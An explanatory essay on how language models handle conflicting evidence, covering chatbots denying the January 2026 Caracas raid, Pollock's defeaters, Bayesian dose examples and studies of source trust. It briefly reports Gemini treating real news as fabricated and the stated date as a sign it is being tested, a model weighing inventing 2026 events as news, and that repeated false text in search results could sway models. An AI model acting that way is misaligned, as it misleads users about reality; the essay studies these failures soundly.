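On 3 January 2026, a few hours after the US raid on Caracas, *Wired* asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity a question that assumed the raid had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reports that *Wired* ran the test a little before 9 am Eastern time, using the free default versions of the first three. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and denied that anyone had captured Maduro. It then attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines and social media misinformation, as Marcus notes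 in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity also denied the capture, while Claude and Gemini answered correctly.

*Wired* called the errors expected behaviour, because a model can't know what happened after its training data ended, which for this version of ChatGPT was September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. Researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers conclude that the system had failed to search the first time. Perplexity's spokesman similarly said that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computation on it.

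That explains why the models lacked the news, but not why they denied it. ChatGPT's memory supported the claim that nobody had captured Maduro by September 2024, but its answer was about January 2026, sixteen months later. The question was itself evidence of an invasion, since people ask about one far more often when it has happened. Without a search, the models should have said that they had no information about recent events and that the raid might have taken place. Perplexity limited part of its answer to "late 2025", but it also told the user that such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

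A model can also have the right date and fail to use it. In January 2026, Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) reported that Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, correctly gave the current year as 2026 but denied that 2027 was next year. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same mistake before correcting themselves, and Gemini 3 answered correctly. The sentence "2027 is not next year" was true when these models' training data was written, so they may have repeated it from memory without recalculating. Mint's *Google's AI overview says 2026 is next year. Elon Musk reacts* (2026) describes another case, in which AI Overview wrongly gave the current year as 2025.

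Search doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* (Tom's Guide, September 2026) put five questions to three chatbots. ChatGPT got all five right, Gemini four and Claude two, even though Claude had search enabled. Three of the questions were about the present state of things, such as the newest iPhone, and the chatbots got four of those nine answers wrong. They all correctly answered the other two questions, which were about the winner of the 2026 World Cup and a feature added in a named version of Apple's software. The test is tiny and informal, but the pattern makes sense because a page about the newest iPhone goes out of date, unlike a page about the 2026 final.

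A correct answer can also hide a model's doubts about the date. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, Gemini 3.0 Pro nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but its reasoning treated real search results as satire, simulation or speculation. When the prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, the model took this as further evidence that it was being tested. A model that treats every sign of the true date as evidence of a test can't learn the date from its input.

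These doubts can also do harm. Asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model considered that the user might want a forecast written as current news. A user who received one could easily mistake invented events for real ones. One reader of the post suggests correcting the prior directly by telling models in training that their knowledge will be months out of date, and that search results will surprise them as much as they would a person who had spent those months in a cave. Another reader wonders whether the suspicion is a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a document to take control of a model. If so, developers would have to make models more willing to believe surprising news without making them more likely to follow instructions in the pages that report it.

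## A drug dose and a retraction notice: two kinds of reason for doubt

Based on its training, a model would give a drug's starting dose as 5 mg, but a scanned information sheet in its input lists 50 mg. Both figures are for the same drug and patients, and the recommendation hasn't changed since training, so at least one is wrong. The user then mentions that the hospital's scanner often drops decimal points, which would turn "5.0 mg" into "50 mg". This is a good reason to trust the sheet less, even though it provides no information about the drug.

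In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, the philosopher John Pollock (2001) divides reasons for doubt into two kinds. Suppose P is a good but inconclusive reason to believe Q. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to deny Q. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to doubt that P would be false if Q were false. For example, if a vase looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. Learning that red lights are shining on it undercuts this reason, but doesn't suggest that the vase is some other colour, since red things look red in red light too.

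In the dose case, the sheet and the model's stored belief rebut each other, because each is a reason to think the other's figure is false. The news about the scanner undercuts the sheet, but the sheet doesn't undercut the news. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives a similar example with people. You have seen many white swans and believe that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that some aren't, which rebuts your belief. Then Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert might still be right by accident, but you no longer have a reason to believe him.

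An undercutter is easy to miss because it needn't contradict anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* points out that a person can learn something consistent with all their beliefs and still have to give one up. "The scanner drops decimal points" and "the dose is 50 mg" can both be true, so a program that only checks its documents for contradictions would find none.

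### The dose in odds

Suppose the model's prior odds on 50 mg, as against 5 mg, are 1 to 99. If the dose is 50 mg, the sheet has a 0.9 chance of showing 50. If the dose is 5 mg, the sheet has a 0.001 chance of showing 50, through a misprint. The likelihood ratio is therefore 900, and the odds after reading the sheet are 900 to 99, or about 9 to 1 in favour of 50 mg. The model should change its answer even though it initially gave 5 mg a probability of 99%.

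With the faulty scanner, the chance of reading 50 when the dose is 5 mg might be 0.2. The likelihood ratio falls to 4.5, and the odds become 4.5 to 99, or about 1 to 22.

| What the model knows about the scan | Chance of reading 50 if the dose is 5 mg | Likelihood ratio | Odds on 50 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner works | 0.001 | 900 | 9 to 1 |
| It often drops decimal points | 0.2 | 4.5 | 1 to 22 |
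| It had this fault, but a log records a repair | 0.021 | 43 | 1 to 2.3 |
| It is as likely to print 50 for either dose | 0.9 | 1 | 1 to 99 |

If the model had been told about the fault before seeing any sheet, its odds on 50 mg would have stayed at 1 to 99. A pure undercutter only weakens other evidence, so by itself it doesn't change the odds on a claim. A rebutter, such as a second sheet that gives 5 mg, would lower the odds on 50 mg even without the first sheet.

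Only the last row is a complete undercut, in which the sheet doesn't change the probability of 50 mg. In the second row, the sheet still raises that probability from 1% to about 4%. Pollock earlier treated defeat as all or nothing, but in the 2001 paper he accepts that a defeater too weak to defeat an inference may still weaken its conclusion.

The third row contains a defeater of a defeater. In the swan example, Simon's remark defeats Herbert's, so you can again believe that all swans are white. The repair log likewise restores the reason to believe the sheet, but only as far as the model can trust the log. If there is a 10% chance that the repair failed, the chance of a false 50 is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.021. The model's memory is then slightly more likely to be right than the sheet, even though the repair probably worked.

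### Whether probabilities capture undercutting

Pollock himself didn't think degrees of justification behave like probabilities. He held that an argument is as strong as its weakest link, and that two arguments for the same conclusion don't justify it any better than the stronger one alone.

Both principles have strange implications for the dose. Suppose the sheet can be trusted only if the scan is accurate, the sheet is current, the drug's name is right and the patient is an adult, and each condition independently has a 0.9 probability of holding. The probability that all four hold is about 0.66, but the first principle counts only the weakest link and gives 0.9. Anyone about to give the drug should prefer 0.66, because the sheet could mislead them if any one condition failed. The second principle implies that another sheet from an independent source adds no support to the first. Pollock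 could reply that the sheets' agreement is a new and stronger reason, but that seems to concede most of what the probability theorist wanted.

Other work has tried to recover Pollock's distinctions without giving up probability. Verheij, in *Arguments and Their Strength*, treats reasons and defeaters within standard probability theory, including Pollock's puzzles about arguments that defeat themselves or one another. *Pollock on probability in epistemology* (2010) also defends Bayesians against some of his criticisms. The table is based on the simplest proposal, which is that D undercuts E as evidence for H if E supports H less once D is known.

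A single probability doesn't record this. Suppose the scanner works, but a second sheet gives 5 mg and is 200 times as probable if the right dose is 5 mg as if it is 50 mg. The odds on 50 mg fall from 9 to 1 to about 1 to 22, as they did with the faulty scanner. But news of a repair should raise the odds in the scanner case and not change them in the second-sheet case. To respond correctly, the model needs probabilities for the dose, for the scanner's condition, and for what the sheet would read given each combination of the two. A reasoner who has all of these can handle the example with ordinary conditioning.

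Real reasoners rarely have them all. Nobody lists every way a scan can go wrong before reading it, and some philosophers argue that no purely probabilistic definition correctly separates certain kinds of defeat. Also, in practice, a reader who concludes that the dose is 50 mg with probability 0.90, and then forgets the sheet, can't use later news about the scanner to revise that number. Much of a language model's stored knowledge is likewise kept without the reasons for it.

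### Doubts about one's own memory

So far the undercutter has been a reason to doubt the sheet, but a model can also have reasons to doubt itself. Philosophers call this *higher-order* doubt. Suppose a pilot works out that she has enough fuel, then learns that she is flying at an altitude where people make mistakes in arithmetic without noticing. She now has a reason to doubt her ability to do the sum, although what she learned isn't about fuel and doesn't make the sum itself any less valid.

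One response is to estimate how often one's own beliefs are wrong, and Wu and colleagues provide figures for doing this with GPT-4o. Without a document, it answered 58% of their questions about drug doses correctly, while the average probability it gave to the tokens of its answers was 0.82. Llama 3, a smaller model from Meta, was right 32% of the time with an average of 0.79. On Olympic records, GPT-4o was right 63% of the time, but its average was only 0.50. Token probabilities measure confidence imperfectly, but GPT-4o's exceeded its accuracy on drug doses and fell below it on Olympic records, which suggests that a model should correct its confidence separately for each subject.

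In the dose example, suppose the model learns that its memory for doses is right 58% of the time, and gives 50 mg a probability of 0.05. The prior odds on 50 mg are then about 1 to 12 instead of 1 to 99. Even with the faulty scanner, the sheet brings them to about 1 to 2.6, which is too close to act on without checking.

Wu and colleagues tried a rough version of this correction. They ranked each answer from memory against the model's other answers from memory, and each answer from a document against its other answers from documents, then kept whichever of the two ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy across all subjects rose from 62% to 75% on the cases where memory or the document was right. The model also kept a wrong answer from memory more often, in 9% of cases instead of 2%.

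The instrument approach works less well when the doubt is about reasoning itself. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that this approach can't coherently handle real uncertainty about what rationality requires. A model told that it weighs evidence badly has to weigh that report with the same faulty ability. A stored dose is easier to handle, because the model can treat "my memory returns 5 mg" as one more piece of evidence.

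Not every remark about a model's origins gives it a reason for doubt. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) lists prompts designed to talk a model out of a belief. One says that the model repeats the claim only because the claim was in its training data, and another says that it should therefore treat all claims as equally uncertain. This argument has the form of an undercutter but is a poor one. A model's answers come from its training data, but that gives it a reason to doubt a particular answer only if the data was likely to contain that answer even if it were false. It also doesn't follow that all claims are equally uncertain, since training data is much more reliable on some subjects than on others. Another prompt asks the model to trust the user instead of the anonymous people who wrote its training texts, which assumes that the user's word needs no support.

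### Drug doses with graded errors

The dose questions in *ClashEval*, Wu and colleagues' 2024 dataset, closely match the example. The researchers took drug pages from UpToDate, a reference site that doctors use, and had GPT-4o write questions whose answers were in milligrams. After filtering, 249 questions remained. The researchers then multiplied the dose on each page by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10.

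When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with a psychiatric disorder, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. The reference page gives 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 30 when shown the unaltered page and 45 when the page was changed to 45, but it answered 20 when the page gave 3, 12 or 300. Across the dataset, models followed a page less often the further its figure was from their own answer, and Claude Opus followed wrong pages 30% less than GPT-4o at the same distance. Models also followed the page less when they were more confident in their remembered answer. For every ten-point increase in that answer's probability, the rate of following the page fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

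Under Bayes' rule, the model should reject 300 mg if it gives such a dose a very low prior. An undercutter would also be most likely for this dose, because a misplaced decimal point turns 30 into 300, while no equally common slip turns 30 into 45. GPT-4o accepted 45 mg, the error that was harder to explain. This may still have been reasonable, because the altered pages came from a respected reference work and the model had no sign that anyone had tampered with them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset contains far more errors than ordinary documents do.

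The size of an error didn't always protect the model. Its remembered time for an Olympic speed-skating record was 49.45 seconds, yet it accepted a page that gave more than eight minutes. (The question itself is faulty. It asks about the 10,000 metres, which nobody skates in 49.45 seconds, although the dataset counts this as correct.)

GPT-4 also followed the page less when the prompt invited it to use its own judgement than when the prompt told it to stick strictly to the text, and its confidence had a stronger effect under the first prompt. This is sensible, but it is a response to instructions. The experiment included no news about a scanner, so it tests how models respond to a rebuttal and not to an undercutter.

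### When the study behind a belief falls

Suppose a model has learned that a drug shortens recovery from flu. The only evidence was one clinical trial, and the supplied document is the journal's notice retracting the trial because nobody could verify its patient records. The notice undercuts the trial but isn't evidence that the drug is useless, so it should bring the model's belief back to roughly where it would have been without the trial.

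But the model may not know that its belief came from that trial. Training doesn't label claims with their sources, and the model may have learned this one from news stories and textbooks that never named the study. It could fully accept the notice, trust the trial less, and still answer that the drug works.

Philosophers disagree about whether the notice would be a defeater for such a reader. Scott Sturgeon holds that an undercutter defeats a belief only in combination with a second belief about what the first is based on. *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018) rejects this and defends Pollock. McGrath takes a middle position in *Undercutting Defeat*, arguing that an undercutter doesn't depend on beliefs about your own beliefs when you infer a conclusion from evidence, but that Pollock's account faces problems when your justification doesn't come from an inference.

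A model that simply recalls the drug's effect looks more like the second case. On Sturgeon's view, then, its unchanged answer might not be irrational, but it could still harm a patient. The model would do better to estimate how likely its belief is to depend on the trial. Suppose it gives the drug's effect a probability of 0.9 and thinks there is a 60% chance that this rests on the trial alone. If so, losing the trial lowers the probability to 0.2. If there is other good evidence, the probability stays at 0.9. The new probability is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48, so the model should no longer state the effect as a fact, even though it hasn't traced the source of its belief. It could then search for other trials.

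The reason for a retraction matters too. If the researchers lost their records, the result is only unsupported. If they invented the data, they may have done so because the real results were disappointing, in which case the notice is also weak evidence that the result is false.

### Do models know about retractions?

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access whether each of 161 articles had been retracted. He gave them the title and abstract of each article but no retraction notice. All the articles had attracted a lot of attention online, and journals had retracted them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered no for 82% of the articles, Google's Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 for 88%.

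The models did retain some information about retractions, since all three correctly recognised the same 14, when chance would have produced an overlap of about 0.5. But they often explained a "no" by pointing out that the supplied text didn't mention a retraction, as if the question were about the text. When the title began with "RETRACTED:", they noticed in eight of nine cases. So these models usually detect an undercutter printed on the page but seldom retrieve one from memory.

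On tens of thousands of ordinary articles, the models wrongly claimed a retraction in about 0.1% of their answers, sometimes inventing a notice. But retraction is so uncommon that 55 of the 63 claims of retraction on the full texts were still wrong. A "no" is almost no evidence that an article is sound, because the models gave it for nearly all sound articles and more than four-fifths of the retracted ones.

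Even correct answers tended to come with the wrong reason. Gemma attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data. According to the official notice, the paper misdescribed the materials and measurements, and others had questioned the reliability of its electrical data. These are ordinary undercutters, and less serious charges than fabrication.

Thelwall also asked the models whether articles contained clear errors in their methods. Gemma reported such errors in at least 97% of each journal's articles. Like the "giveaways" Gemini found in genuine web pages, these reports are almost no evidence against any particular article.

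Corrections may also fail to reach the text that models are trained on. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) studies how long citations of withdrawn papers stay in the encyclopedia, and notes that Wikipedia is a basic training source for language models. A model trained on a copy that an editor hadn't yet repaired would learn the claim without the retraction. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) includes an example of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, confidently repeating an invalidated finding. Thelwall's models are also modest by current standards, and a product with web search can look up an article's status, though it may not do so.

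### Noticing a correction without using it

A model given the undercutter directly shouldn't have to recall it, but it still has to change its conclusion. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models on generated conversations in which new facts arrive one turn at a time and formal logic determines what follows at each turn. Nearly all the models accepted evidence for their current conclusion more readily than evidence against it. Several correctly identified a new fact as weakening the conclusion but kept the conclusion.

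A statement can still influence a language model's predictions after the text explicitly corrects it. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) used short texts that put a meeting on Thursday and then corrected the day to Monday. Comparison texts put a dinner on Thursday instead, so that the model saw the word equally often. In eight of nine models, the corrected statement raised the log-odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" by 0.6 to 2.3 relative to the comparison, multiplying the odds by about 2 to 10. In the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lowered them.

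To find the cause, the researchers blocked parts of the models' computation from using the first statement. In six models, blocking only the final answer from using it did not change the effect. The effect disappeared when they blocked all the later text from using it, so the old value had been reaching the answer through later words, including the correction itself. *Lost with a Map* (2026) likewise found that an outdated value in a conversation had a measurable influence several turns after it was replaced.

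A small influence could be rational, since corrections are sometimes wrong and someone once thought the meeting was on Thursday. These measurements also don't show that the models gave the wrong day, because very low odds can still be low after a tenfold increase. The effect matters more when the evidence is closely balanced, as it was after the scanner's repair.

A sharper test of undercutting would be to give a model the same drug sheet with and without a sentence about the scanner, and to state both error rates. With the figures used here, that sentence should lower the log-odds of 50 mg by 5.3, whatever dose the model remembered.

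## One claim, many news sites: judging the content and judging the source

Suppose a language model estimates that Haiti had 50 pupils per teacher in 1984, and a news site then reports 150. A reader can judge the report by its content, since 150 pupils per teacher is hard to believe, or by its source, since some sites get such figures right more often than others. The two judgements should also affect each other, because an absurd figure is a reason to trust the site less, and the site's carefulness is a reason to take a strange figure seriously.

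Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested both kinds of judgement with a set of questions and sources called Learn2Discern. They collected 4,248 questions with numerical answers from trivia, opinion polls, World Bank statistics and real search queries. In each trial, they asked a model a question, told it that a named news site had given a certain answer, and asked again. They used 132 real news sites, half with high reliability scores and half with low ones, according to earlier work that combined several sets of ratings. Each half had equal numbers of sites with low, medium and high popularity. The site's answer was the true one multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, and high-reliability sites were as likely as low-reliability ones to give a figure three times too high.

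The researchers proposed three axioms for how a model should respond:

- *Source discernment*: it should update more for a more reliable source.
- *Truth discernment*: it should update more when the claim would bring it closer to the truth.
- *Correct defence*: if its first answer was right, it should keep that answer when a claim conflicts with it.

Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, the size of the update had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Truth discernment ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the worst at defending correct answers (53%), and GPT-5 was the best (92%). When a model's first answer was wrong, it moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it.

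Larger and newer models mostly did better on truth discernment and correct defence, but they didn't improve on source discernment, where GPT-5 scored 0.03 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.06. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so current models may use sources better.

### Misjudging a site, or ignoring one's own judgement

A model might treat good and bad sites alike because it can't tell them apart, or because it can but doesn't use that information. To separate these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues told models to rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 and then to update more for more reliable sites. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the sites' actual scores, so the models could tell the sites apart moderately well. Their updates correlated at 0.09 with the actual scores and at 0.46 with their own ratings.

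Both explanations are therefore partly right. The models misjudged many sites, and they followed their own ratings only loosely, even when explicitly told to use them. The value of 0.46 may also overstate how closely they followed them. The models rated each site after seeing its figure, so an absurd figure could have lowered both the rating and the update, even if the model had used nothing it already knew about the site. Asking for the rating before showing the figure would test this.

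The models' responses might be defensible because a user's remark about what a site said is weak evidence, whatever the site. To provide stronger evidence, the researchers told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that the models had searched the web and verified that the site gave the figure, or showed them the figure as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.00 and 0.04, with no reliable change in either model.

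Another prompt described the task as Bayesian updating and told the models to weigh each source by its reliability. This improved source discernment, but the models updated too much overall and gave up more of their correct answers.

### What a reader can't see

The axioms sound reasonable, and most of the 299 American chatbot users who read descriptions of them agreed. But truth discernment and correct defence both measure a reader against the true answer, which the reader can't see. Suppose the model's estimate of 50 pupils is a rough guess, as likely to be too high as too low. If one site says 40 and another says 60, the model has no reason to prefer either, yet truth discernment requires it to move further towards whichever is nearer the truth. If a model guesses the right number by luck and then hears a different one from an excellent source, it should change its answer, but correct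 defence counts the change as a failure.

People who rely on the answers care about the outcome, so scores like these are still useful to them. But the scores can't show that a model reasoned badly from the information it had.

Source discernment avoids this problem but doesn't account for the content of the claim. If the model has good grounds to think the ratio was below 80, it should hardly move towards 150, even when a good site reports that figure. Four of the five multipliers in the experiment produce false figures, so a well-informed reader would often have been right to treat good and bad sites alike. The reliability scores may also be a poor guide to accuracy on this subject, since a site that misleads about politics can still copy a World Bank figure correctly. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that credibility can depend on the claim.

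There is also a problem with measuring updates by their size. Suppose the true ratio is 40, the model says 50, and it then adopts whatever figure it hears. It moves by 10 for the true figure, by 30 for a figure of 20 or 80, and by 70 for a figure of 120. Its truth discernment on this question would be about −0.8, although it simply believes everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's −0.25 may therefore reflect ordinary credulity. A better measure would be the share α of the distance that the model moves, as in

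new answer = old answer + α × (claim − old answer).

The credulous model would have α = 1 every time, so its discernment would be zero. Ashkinaze and colleagues use this equation to simulate how much errors would fall if discernment improved, but not to score the models.

These objections don't fully excuse the models. The researchers also compared trials that had the same question and the same multiplier but different sites, which keeps the content fixed. In every model, the more reliable site produced the larger update in only 51 or 52% of these comparisons. (Ties count as half, and since the models didn't change their answer in 48% of all trials, there must have been many ties.)

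The models also handled new figures best on subjects where they were already accurate. Across 65 combinations of model and dataset, the accuracy of the first answers correlated at 0.58 with how often the models made good updates rather than bad ones. Judging figures by their content would produce this pattern, because it requires knowledge of the subject. But the source matters most when a reader knows little, and the models were far less accurate about countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than about its members. For a figure about Haiti's schools in 1984, the site's reputation may be most of the evidence a model has.

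### Learning about the claim and the source together

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann developed a way to judge a claim and its source together. In a simple version of their model, a reliable source asserts only true claims, and an unreliable one asserts claims at random, regardless of the facts. The reader doesn't know which kind a given source is.

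Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain bridge has collapsed. A news site that the reader considers 80% likely to be reliable then reports that it has. There are four possibilities, since the report may be true or false and the site may be reliable or unreliable.

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance that the site asserts the claim | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
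| Reliable site, true claim | 0.008 | 1 | 7.4% |
| Reliable site, false claim | 0.792 | 0 | 0% |
| Unreliable site, true claim | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.9% |
| Unreliable site, false claim | 0.198 | 0.5 | 91.7% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the total, 0.108. The claim is true in the first and third rows, which add up to about 0.08, up from 0.01 before the report. The site is reliable in the first two rows, which add up to about 0.07, down from 0.80. The report's likelihood ratio of 9 isn't enough to make the claim probable, so the most likely explanation is that the site was guessing.

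Trust falls this steeply partly because the model assumes that a reliable site never errs. If reliable sites were wrong 1% of the time, the probability that this site is reliable would fall only to about 0.14. Under the original assumption, reporting a claim with a prior probability of 0.5 would raise the claim's probability to 0.90 and leave trust in the site at 0.80. If the claim's prior probability were 0.9, trust would rise to 0.88.

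In general, if an unreliable site asserts the claim with probability a, hearing the claim should raise the reader's trust in the site when the claim's prior is above a and lower it when the prior is below a. A low prior alone therefore doesn't count against a source. Suppose the claim is one of 100 equally likely numbers, and an unreliable site picks among them at random. Both the prior and a are then 0.01. The claim's probability rises to 0.80, and trust in the site doesn't change, as with the newspaper that printed a winning lottery number. A report of a collapsed bridge should lower trust in the site if careless sites publish such stories far more often than bridges collapse. A site that gains from a false story may publish it even more often.

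### When the surprising claims are true

This reasoning can go badly wrong when the reader's priors are wrong. If the same site asserts a second, unrelated claim with a prior of 0.01, the probability that the site is reliable falls below 0.002. Each claim then ends at a probability of about 0.012, so the second report undoes nearly all the effect of the first.

If both claims are true, the reader has come to distrust an honest site because it reported things the reader didn't know. The reader then learns less from the site as it reports more such news. A language model is especially prone to this mistake, because true news from after its training can look improbable to it. Gemini made much the same mistake when it treated genuine articles from 2025 as forgeries.

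The reader can correct mistaken distrust of a site by checking one of the claims. If somebody the reader trusts completely confirms that the bridge collapsed, the first site becomes 89% likely to be reliable, higher than where it started. Its next claim with a prior of 0.01 would then reach 0.15. But the reader can make this correction only by remembering why they came to distrust the site. A program that stored just the two results, 0.08 for the claim and 0.07 for the site, would lose the information that the two were likely to be right or wrong together. It would then accept that the bridge collapsed but still distrust the site that had reported it.

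Other sources can also help, even if the reader can't check any of them. In the next table, each source starts with an 80% chance of being reliable and reports independently of the others.

| Sources that assert the claim | Probability of the claim | Probability that each source is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Four such sources together outweigh the prior and also make one another more credible, because four guessers would seldom all make the same false claim. A reader that judged each site separately, and dismissed it as untrustworthy before opening the next, would miss this strong evidence of a collapse.

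### Copies of one report

The table assumes that each source makes mistakes independently of the others. If three sites reprint the same report from a news agency, the reader has only one report, and the claim's probability should stay at 0.08 instead of rising to 0.88. Once the agency has published, the copies will appear whether or not the bridge collapsed, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1.

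Often the reader can't tell whether a site copied. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the second site repeats the first and a 30% chance that it made its own enquiries. If the claim is true, the second site asserts it with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, and if the claim is false, with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. The second report therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 instead of 9, and the probability of the claim rises only to 0.11, compared with 0.45 for two independent sites. A copy is stronger evidence if the copying site checks what it reprints, since it would then drop some false reports.

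In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how models respond to repetition. They gave 13 models with public weights two tables about a fictional person, place or thing that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They then attributed the tables to four types of fictional sources: government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. They measured preferences by comparing the probability of each answer with and without the source labels, and they presented the tables in both orders.

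All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Most models rarely chose "can't be answered" when they had that option.

The researchers then set a government agency against social media users in three ways. The last column gives the average change in the models' preference from the baseline of one table on each side.

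| Evidence on the users' side | Number of users | Copies of their table | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user has a separate table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| Both users appear above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| One user's table appears twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

When the table with the users' answer appeared twice, every model preferred that answer to the agency's, even if both copies came from the same user. When a single copy had two users listed above it, the models kept their original preference for the agency's answer.

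It could be reasonable for a model to believe two independent users over one agency. If each user's report had a likelihood ratio of 4 and the agency's had a ratio of 9, the users' combined ratio would be 16, which is higher than the agency's. By the same reasoning, the model should also believe the two users when both their names appear above a single table, and it should give one user no extra weight for repeating the same table. The models responded mainly to the number of copies and hardly to the number of users. Anyone who can get the same false text into a model's search results several times could exploit this.

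Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases didn't fully restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success with further training. Using only newspapers and private individuals as sources, they trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer when a table was repeated as the original model gave when it wasn't. They then tested it with government agencies and social media users. In that test, the training and a prompt about credibility together reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2. Removing duplicates before the model reads them would be simpler, but the researchers note that this is harder in a realistic search system than with their artificial tables, and that it should take the sources into account.

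### Why one study found a ranking and the other hardly any

The two studies tested different things, so their seemingly conflicting results on whether the source influences a model don't necessarily contradict each other. In the experiment with invented facts, the models had no stored answers and both details were equally plausible, so the source was almost the only reason to choose one table over the other. In Learn2Discern, the model had its own answer to weigh against each figure, and most of the figures were false.

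The sources also differed. A model can tell from the words "Civil Registry" in a name what type of institution it is, even if the institution is fictional, but to rank two real news sites it has to know something about each. Schuster and colleagues also used a more sensitive measure. They read the probabilities of the answers directly, so they could detect small shifts, whereas a model that becomes slightly less sure of its figure may still write down the same number.

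The studies agree that models tend to favor popular sources. Schuster and colleagues found that all their models tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Preferring the larger of two newspapers could be sensible for a reader who knows nothing else about them, since a large paper may have more editors and more to lose from mistakes. But popularity is a poor guide in Learn2Discern, where popular sites were no more likely than obscure ones to be in the reliable half.

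Both studies also found a gap between how models rate sources and how they use them. Schuster and colleagues asked their models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models showed the same preference as in their answers about the tables, but more strongly. In 38 others, the preference reversed. A model's rating of a source therefore does not reliably predict how much weight the source will get in its answers.

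### How the sentence presents the claim

Sometimes the wording is the only clue to where a statement came from. A reader who takes the statement as established should respond to it fully, but one who knows only that somebody said it should allow for the chance that it is false.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested this with short descriptions of scenes, each followed by a hypothesis about it and a sentence that made the hypothesis more or less likely. That sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In all 15 combinations of model and settings, the "learned" version moved the probability in the right direction, by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. The "someone said" version moved it less in 13 of them, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The exceptions were Qwen3.5-4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

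The size of this discount can be read as a degree of trust. GPT-6.1 Sol moved 25.3 points on average for a learned fact and 5.4 points less for hearsay, or about 79% as far. That would be right if the anonymous remark had a 79% chance of being true and carried no information if false. gpt-oss-120b moved about 95% as far, which seems high for an unnamed speaker. Jhang does not say how large the discount should be, because the people who wrote the sentences recorded only which direction each should move the model, not how far.

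Discounting a source should shrink the effect of what it says without reversing it. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, even a source that is probably guessing can't make a claim less likely by asserting it. Yet in all seven set-ups where Jhang reports the comparison, hearsay moved probabilities in the wrong direction more often than learned facts did. In Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, the share of such movements rose from 7.9% to 12.5%. In a further set-up, one scene showed two college football players, and the added sentence claimed that the players were all ten years old. Gemma 4 26B's probability for the hypothesis fell from 80% to 0% when the sentence was presented as a learned fact, but rose to 100% when it was presented as hearsay. Jhang interprets this as the model dismissing a remark that contradicts the scene, but a dismissed remark should have left the probability at 80%. Some of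 these reversals are probably noise, since the models' answers also varied when Jhang repeated the same prompt.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 ways of expressing a false claim, such as that London is the capital of France. The analysis covered 16 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and used only facts that each model answered correctly without the claim. A model counted as following the claim if it said both that London was the capital and that Paris wasn't.

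Some of the differences make sense. Models followed the claim more than average when the speaker cited an authority like the World Factbook, and less when the speaker said "might be" or reported what their brother believes. But models also followed it more when the speaker addressed them like a small child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London") or made an emotional appeal, though neither is evidence about France's capital.

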